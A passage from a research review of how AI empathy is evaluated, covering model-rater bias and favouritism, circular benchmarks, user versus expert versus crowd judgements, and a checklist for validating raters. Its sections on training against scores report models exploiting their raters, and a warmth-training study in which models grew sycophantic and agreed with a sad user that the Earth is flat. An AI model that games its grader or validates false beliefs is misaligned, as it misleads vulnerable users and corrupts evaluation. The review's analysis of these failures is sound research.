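Model raters may favour related models. GPT-4-turbo scored GPT-4o's actions an average of 0.57 points higher than LLaVA's, excluding legality, so a bias of that size towards a related model could account for the whole difference. Some evidence suggests that favouritism is not the full explanation. GPT-4o did better on legality too, which a script checks. Chen and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions of scenarios with the originals, which GPT-4-turbo had written, and GPT-4o's wording was closer to the originals than GPT-4-turbo's own (19.1 against 14.1 on a standard measure).

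The last row of the table is an example of possible preference leakage. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 on responses that GPT-4o had chosen. GPT-4o, given nearly the same instructions, then preferred the trained model's responses to GPT-4-turbo's. This shows that Llama had learned to produce responses that GPT-4o prefers, which aren't necessarily more empathetic. The five examples, which all favour the longer response, may have shaped that preference. The human annotators also preferred Llama's responses, so the improvement was probably real, but the comparison would have been close to meaningless without them.

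More seriously, a circular design makes shared mistakes hard to detect. Suppose GPT-4 models are all biased towards offering an upset person water and soothing music. The scenarios will tend to suit that response, the reference answers will include it, the tested models will produce it and the rater will score it highly. People can catch such mistakes, but they had a small part in this benchmark of 10,000 samples. They labelled five examples, rated 50 samples and compared ten pairs of responses. They also wrote the rubrics, including the adaptability rubric's warning about water and the radio.

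Chen and colleagues could easily have tested for circularity by having another company's model rescore the responses. For a more thorough test, they could have replaced some of the scenarios and reference answers with ones written by people and checked whether the models still ranked in the same order.

### Changing the question, changing the answer

A language model produces a score by continuing the text of its instructions, so anything in them can affect the score. According to EmpathyAgent's main text, GPT-4-turbo scored each dimension from 1 to 10, but the scale in the published instructions is whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4o's score of 4.50 for adaptability in its plans is 45% of the way up a scale that starts at 0 and 39% of the way up one that starts at 1. The discrepancy hardly matters for comparing GPT-4o with LLaVA, since the rater presumably used the same scale for both, but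 it does matter to anyone who repeats the test using the main text's scale and compares the results.

Larger changes can have larger effects, and not always in a predictable direction. Kumar and colleagues, for example, got mixed results from asking models to reason first. Describing each point on the scale should help, because it leaves less open to interpretation. Researchers can also ask the model for simpler judgements, such as whether the reply names a feeling, and use a fixed formula to turn them into a score. The score then depends less on how the model tends to use numbers, but the simple judgements can still be biased.

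Scores can also change when the instructions stay the same. Models usually generate words partly at random, so two runs can produce different scores. Averaging several runs reduces this variation. If one reply's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 across runs, the average of nine runs has a standard deviation of 0.2. Turning the randomness off makes the score repeatable but not more accurate. A company may also update a model without changing its name, which can shift all the scores at once.

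### When the score becomes the target

A rater's bias does more damage in training than in testing. If a rater gives extra points for metaphors, a model trained on its scores will learn to use more of them. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of replies, but a bias pushes scores in the same direction every time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and isn't about empathy, but it illustrates the danger.

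In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model, which gives each response a single score, on their pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They then trained Llama 3 8B to earn high scores from it. Overlap with the reference actions rose from under 1% to 24%, compared with 56% when Llama imitated the preferred responses. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reward model needed more training. They did not measure whether either method made Llama less accurate or more flattering.

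Zhang and colleagues designed EMPA partly to supply training signals, but did not train a model on it. Other researchers did train models on empathy scores. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded a model for using many tactics in each message, it began talking about itself, which shows how easily a reward can have unintended effects. Zheng and colleagues tested their trained model with a judge that had played no part in training it, which is a useful precaution.

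The best evidence on accuracy and flattery comes from training models to sound warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had answers from real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. The rewrites used more expressions of empathy, informal language and validation. The training set contained 3,667 answers, according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They trained five models on it, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

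The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
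| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one illustration, a user who feels down about everything suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects the user, but the warm model offers sympathy and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama on one test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, so the training process itself did not explain the warm models' errors. GPT-4o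 marked the answers, including its own, but the researchers checked its marks against human annotations, and any bias toward its own answers would mostly have helped both versions of GPT-4o equally.

The experiment tests training on an empathy score only indirectly, because the models were trained to imitate warm answers rather than to raise a score. Optimising for a score could do more harm, since a model can find ways to raise it that appear in no human-approved example. It could do less harm if the score penalised false statements. The rewrites also mixed sympathy with validation, so the results don't show which of the two caused the errors. If validation did, a model might learn to comfort people without endorsing their beliefs. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

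The findings are worrying for robots meant to comfort people, because their users will often be sad and sometimes mistaken. The woman on the stairs is both sad and mistaken when she says that her father was only tired and will recognize her tomorrow. A robot's empathy score could rise as it became more willing to agree with her, and a standard knowledge test might not reveal the problem. Anyone who trains a robot on empathy should therefore test its accuracy with questions from sad users who hold false beliefs.

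### How to check a model rater before using it

The numbers below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. **Decide what the scores are for.** Write down whether they will rank agents, decide which replies pass or train a model. Fix the rater's exact version, its instructions, its scale and the largest error that would be acceptable.
2. **Collect human ratings.** Have at least three people rate 200 responses on each dimension. Include responses from every agent under comparison and some written by people, with plenty that are close in quality. Use half to improve the instructions and keep the other half for the final check.
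3. **Compare each dimension separately.** Calculate the rater's agreement with people, the agreement among the people themselves and the average difference in scores.
4. **Score everything five times.** Use the variation between runs to decide how many to average.
5. **Change one thing at a time.** Make altered copies of about 50 responses, or of the instructions, and compare the results with the table below.
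6. **Measure favouritism.** Compare how generous the rater is to its own relatives with how generous it is to other agents.
7. **Act on the results.** Subtract a constant bias if scores aren't bunched at the top. Drop any dimension that fails, or have people score it.

| Change for step 5 | What a sound rater should do |
|---|---|
| Add three sentences of stock sympathy | Give no extra points |
| Replace plain comfort with metaphors or jargon | Lower the score |
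| Have an unrelated model paraphrase the response | Keep the score about the same |
| Give the character different needs, so that the response no longer suits | Lower the scores for adaptability and individual understanding |
| Make a comforting statement false | Give no extra points, and deduct some if the rubric covers truth |
| Reword the instructions without changing their meaning | Keep the score about the same |
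| Swap the order of two responses in a comparison | Choose the same one |

For step 6, let $m$ be the rater's average score and $h$ the human average for the same responses:

$$\text{favouritism} = (m_{\text{own}} - h_{\text{own}}) - (m_{\text{other}} - h_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose a rater gives agents from its own model family 8.1 where people give 7.2, and gives other agents 7.3 where people give 6.9. It overrates its own family by 0.9 points and other agents by 0.4, so its favouritism is 0.5 points. In Badawi and colleagues' study, single scores differed from the human ones by about 0.9 points after removing the average bias. With differences of that size, 100 responses in each group will measure favouritism to within about 0.25 points. With 25 in each group, the margin is about 0.5 points, which is too wide to detect the favouritism in this example.

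A rater used in training needs further checks, because the model being trained will keep producing new kinds of replies. Every few rounds, people and a judge from another company should both rate a fresh sample of replies. If the training score keeps rising while the human ratings stay flat or fall, the model is learning to exploit the rater, and its developers should pause training and correct the rubric.

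## Whose judgement should the scores match: the user's, the expert's or the crowd's?

Suppose the robot tells the woman on the stairs, "You did everything right today." She feels relieved and would give it 9 out of 10 for empathy. A crowd worker who reads the transcript gives it 8. A counsellor gives it 4, because the robot wasn't at the hospital and can't know what she did. A model rater can't match all three, so the test's designer has to choose whose score it should match.

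The argument for matching the user's judgement is that only users know whether they felt understood. If the aim is to measure perceived empathy, users can report it directly, while experts and the crowd have to guess.

Experts can apply the same standard from one conversation to the next, and they are better at noticing comfort that does harm. Kumar and colleagues found that in 48% of the conversations where experts judged the helper dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, a kind of disagreement that never occurred between two experts.

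Crowd workers are more like the people who will use the robot than experts are. Experts' ideas about good support, such as avoiding unsolicited advice, come from particular schools of counselling, and a person who has had a bad day may not share them.

### Why did the crowd match the people seeking support?

One of the four datasets in Kumar and colleagues' study includes ratings by the people who had asked for support. On the six questions these people answered, their ratings agreed more with the crowd's (median weighted kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). This seems to favour the crowd, though Kumar and colleagues suggest that both groups may simply rate generously out of politeness, which would make their scores similar without any shared insight.

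Generosity can't explain everything. Two groups that gave high scores at random would have a kappa of about 0. But generosity could explain why the experts did worse than the crowd, since weighted kappa falls when one rater is harsher. If both sets of scores are equally spread out, then

$$\kappa_w = \frac{r}{1 + d^2/2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets and $d$ is the gap between their averages, in standard deviations. Suppose the experts ordered the replies just as well as the crowd did, with a correlation of 0.33. For harshness alone to pull their kappa down to 0.11, $d$ would have to be 2, so the experts' average would have to be two standard deviations below the support seekers'. That is a very large gap. Harshness probably explains some of the difference, and the crowd probably did have a somewhat better idea of what the support seekers liked.

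Even so, 0.33 is low. A crowd's score is a poor substitute for asking the user.

### What users expected but never said

In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) had users rate the chatbots' empathy themselves. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations with one of four chatbots about whatever they needed help with, from writing tasks to family conflicts. After each conversation, they rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions of empathy, or marked it as not applicable, and then rated the conversation as a whole.

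Their comments show how much a transcript can leave out. One person typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and got advice about adopting a child. The same person marked replies down for not including videos, but had never asked for any. An observer couldn't have known that the person wanted videos, and it is debatable whether a chatbot should lose points for empathy for failing to guess. Other complaints were easier to foresee. Someone worried about several projects told the chatbot that its list of seven suggestions was overwhelming. It apologised and sent three more, and the user called its empathy "superficial".

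Conversations with at least one reply rated "poor" or "very poor" had overall ratings 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale, after adjusting for the chatbot, the topic and the user's characteristics. A benchmark that averages scores over replies would miss this, because one bad reply in ten barely changes the average. The size of the effect is uncertain because users rated the replies only after the conversation had ended, and someone who was already annoyed may have rated individual replies more harshly.

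Suh and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could predict users' ratings from the conversation. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.37. It chose the right one of five levels 48.7% of the time, compared with 46.7% for always answering "very good". It was within one level 96% of the time, but this was easier because 90% of the conversations were rated "good" or "very good".

Users may not separate empathy from usefulness. Their overall empathy ratings correlated at 0.62 with whether the chatbot had completed the task and at 0.60 with whether they would use it again. Empathic chatbots may really be more helpful, or people who got what they wanted may have given high marks for everything.

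### A coach whose empathy few users noticed

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, used GPT-4o to build three versions of a WhatsApp coach that encouraged people to exercise. One had instructions not to be empathic, one used the model's ordinary manner, and one looked for openings for empathy, such as self-criticism, and responded as health professionals do. Participants switched versions each week for six weeks.

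The users rated the unempathic version 4.62 for empathy on average and the most empathic one 4.96, a difference that wasn't significant. Some thought the unempathic version was the most empathic of the three. One participant "did not really care about it being empathetic", since its job was to get people moving. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the unempathic version significantly lower scores on all three EPITOME dimensions. Its scores for the other two versions didn't differ significantly.

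Gemini's scores also correlated weakly with what users reported after each conversation. For its emotional reactions score, the correlation was 0.25 with how useful users found the advice, 0.16 with their intention to follow it and 0.14 with their confidence that they could. Li and colleagues conclude that empathy can motivate people who don't notice it, and that relying on users' ratings would underestimate its effect.

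The evidence for that conclusion is thin. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in how the conversations rank. The unempathic version also had the highest average ratings for usefulness (4.06, against 3.87 for the most empathic) and for intention to follow the advice, although these differences could easily be due to chance. The correlations may reflect differences between people. Someone who chats openly about a hard week gives the coach more to sympathise with, and may also be more committed to the programme. Intention did rise 0.011 points a day faster with the most empathic version than with the unempathic one. But the main analysis covers only 13 of the 33 people who began, and those who gave up may have felt differently about the coach.

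The study shows that users can overlook a difference in wording that a model rater detects. It also suggests one reason users' ratings run high. One participant admitted they had been afraid to criticise the chatbot in case it got "mad at me".

### Picking the better of two

After the Lend an Ear experiment, in which volunteers tried to comfort a language model, Kumar and colleagues ran another test of their model raters. They showed 150 new participants pairs of conversations from the experiment, each pair about the same trouble, and asked which conversation showed better empathic communication. The table compares the new participants' choices with the model raters' overall scores, which run from −12 to 12.

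| Gap between the two scores | Chose the higher-scored conversation | Prediction of a curve fitted to all the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% | 65% |
| 10 points | 93% | 79% |

People therefore agreed with the model raters about large differences but not about small ones. The AI coach raised volunteers' scores by 2.9 points on average. Kumar and colleagues say an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two thirds of the time, but their fitted curve gives about 58%.

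To rank all 150 conversations, they used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each conversation a strength $\theta$ and assumes that the chance of preferring conversation $i$ to conversation $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

The resulting ranking correlated at 0.75 with the model raters' scores and at 0.85 with a ranking based on the models' choices between pairs.

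This agreement seems to conflict with the crowd's poor record in the earlier study. The difference is probably that choosing between two conversations is easier than rating one on a scale. A generous rater who would give both conversations a 4 still has to pick one, so generosity can't affect the result. Comparison is therefore the better task to give crowd workers.

The test supports the overall score more than the scores for individual dimensions, because no single dimension's score gap significantly predicted whether people would agree with the models. The people choosing were observers, and a language model played the person being comforted, so nobody in the experiment could say whether the comfort had worked.

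### When people know that it is a machine

In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from either another person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, but being told that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard whether the reply came from the AI or a person, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025).

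Later studies mostly found the same two effects, but the sizes differed. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, asked 1,454 people to imagine that they had posted a medical question online, and then to rate one answer for empathy from 1 to 5. Some of the answers were falsely labelled.

| Who really wrote the answer | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
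|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

An answer's real author changed its score by about one point, and the author named on the label changed it by about a third of a point. Chatbot answers labelled as a physician's scored highest, but a service would have to deceive its users to present them that way.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found less evidence of a label effect on ratings of relationship advice. The first experiment found no significant effect, but 31% of participants couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the advice's author. In the second, every page showed the label with an icon, and the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. Festor and colleagues count the effects on cognitive and motivational empathy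 as absent, but they used a strict threshold of 0.01, and the p-values were 0.04 and 0.012. In the first experiment, too, every average was slightly lower under the AI label than the human one. These results fit a small effect on all the ratings better than no effect.

Emotional empathy was the only quality whose ratings depended on the label but not on the real author. This makes sense because raters had to judge whether the author seemed to "experience similar emotions or situations". Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to feel or truly care, so a reader who knows that a machine wrote "I know how much this hurts" has a reason to discount it.

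Human involvement may not offset the lower empathy ratings that come with an AI label. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that people rated advice labelled as coming from both a human and an AI no more empathic than advice labelled as AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an experiment in which even replies labelled as human seemed less empathic the more people suspected that an AI had edited them.

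Whether to tell raters if a person or a machine wrote a response depends on what the score is for. Hiding the author gives a fair comparison of two texts. But someone talking to a robot knows that it is a robot, so blind ratings will probably overestimate how empathic they find it.

### Thirteen wins out of fifteen

Most claims that chatbots show more empathy than doctors are based on blind ratings by observers. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared written answers, mostly to real patients' questions. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the human professionals. The other two were in dermatology. Pooling the 13 studies with suitable data gave chatbots an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen chatbot answer would be rated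 more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

The raters were a mixed group, but none of them had asked the questions.

| Who rated the answers | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Health professionals | 5 |
| Health professionals and stand-in patients | 3 |
| Health professionals and laypeople | 3 |
| Stand-in patients | 1 |
| Medical students | 1 |
| A psychology undergraduate and a trainee psychologist | 1 |
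| Researchers who counted empathic statements | 1 |

Health professionals preferred the chatbot in most of these studies, as did the stand-in patients and laypeople. Ruben and colleagues reused answers that clinicians had rated in one of the 15 studies, and their online participants also preferred the chatbot's. So experts and laypeople can agree about which of two sources is more empathic, at least when the difference is obvious. It often was obvious here. When trained coders rated how hurried the answers seemed on a three-point scale, they gave the physicians' answers 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11. The physicians were replying to strangers on a public forum, so their answers may not show how they treat their own patients.

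Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, usually a single question. The other used the CARE questionnaire, and the chatbot scored only 1.38 points higher on a scale from 10 to 50. That difference, 0.15 standard deviations, was the smallest advantage for a chatbot in the pooled data. One study can't show that better questionnaires shrink the gap, but it is a reason to repeat the others with CARE and to have the patients themselves rate empathy.

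### Culture, age and neurotype

Asking "users" raises the question of which users. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, differences between raters accounted for 27–32% of the variation in scores, and differences between texts for only 19–22%. One person's rating therefore reveals more about that person than about the text. If texts account for a fifth of the variation and each text has its own set of raters, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

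$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8/k}$$

It takes 16 raters to reach 0.80. A panel of three, which is common, reaches only 0.43.

Some of the variation between raters comes from their attitudes to AI. People with a more positive attitude gave higher ratings in both of Festor and colleagues' experiments, so a company that tests a robot on AI enthusiasts will overestimate how empathic other people find it.

The evidence on culture is suggestive but hard to interpret. Howcroft and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues in which rheumatologists and people with lupus rated answers from ChatGPT and from specialists on a scale from 0 to 10. In Chinese, the rheumatologists rated ChatGPT 0.48 points higher than the specialists, while the patients' difference of 0.18 points was not significant. In English, the patients rated ChatGPT 1.32 points higher, while the rheumatologists' difference of 0.13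 points was not significant. Experts and patients therefore disagreed in both languages, but the group that favoured ChatGPT more was different in each. The wording of the answers also changed with the language, so culture may not be the cause.

Age had no significant effect on ratings in either of Festor and colleagues' experiments. In *SENSE-7*, most of the older age groups wanted more empathy than people aged 18 to 25 did, and a poor reply lowered the ratings of those aged 36 to 45 more sharply. But only eight participants were under 26, so these comparisons are shaky. The study had no age group above 65, although older people are among the main intended users of companion robots.

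Neurotype (whether someone is autistic, for example) has received even less attention. Howcroft and colleagues' review includes a study in which health professionals rated answers to questions about autism, so it doesn't show what autistic people thought of those answers. In studies by Festor and colleagues and by Suh and colleagues, participants' scores on questionnaires about their own empathy did not predict how empathic they found the AI. This is at best indirect evidence about neurotype, because neither questionnaire identifies autistic people. Developers who want to know whether a robot suits autistic users will need to ask them.

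### Choosing a judge

For product testing, users should have the final say, because a household robot that leaves its owner feeling misunderstood has failed, even if an expert approves of its transcripts. These users should know that they are talking to a machine, rate conversations about their own concerns and come from the groups that will use the robot. It also helps to record their behaviour, such as whether they keep talking to the robot, since politeness affects behaviour less than it affects ratings. Crowd workers are useful earlier, for choosing between two versions, but they can't tell a developer whether the better version is good enough.

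Experts should judge clinical safety, because someone in crisis may feel understood by a reply that endorses a dangerous belief. Chi and colleagues found that ordinary observers often miss this problem. Expert judgement works best on specific questions, such as whether the reply offered a way to get human help. Experts disagree on broader questions, so several should rate each reply. High ratings from users should never override an expert's finding of harm. Users' complaints still deserve attention, because a person who feels dismissed may stop asking for help.

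Research on how an agent's behaviour affects people needs separate sources for the behaviour and the outcome. Trained observers, or a model rater checked against them, should score what the agent did, while users supply the outcome, preferably something observable such as the number of steps they walked. When the same person rates both the agent's empathy and the result, a good mood can raise both ratings. This may partly explain why empathy correlated at about 0.6 with success in *SENSE-7*, where users rated both, but at no more than 0.25 with usefulness in the coaching study, where a model scored the empathy.
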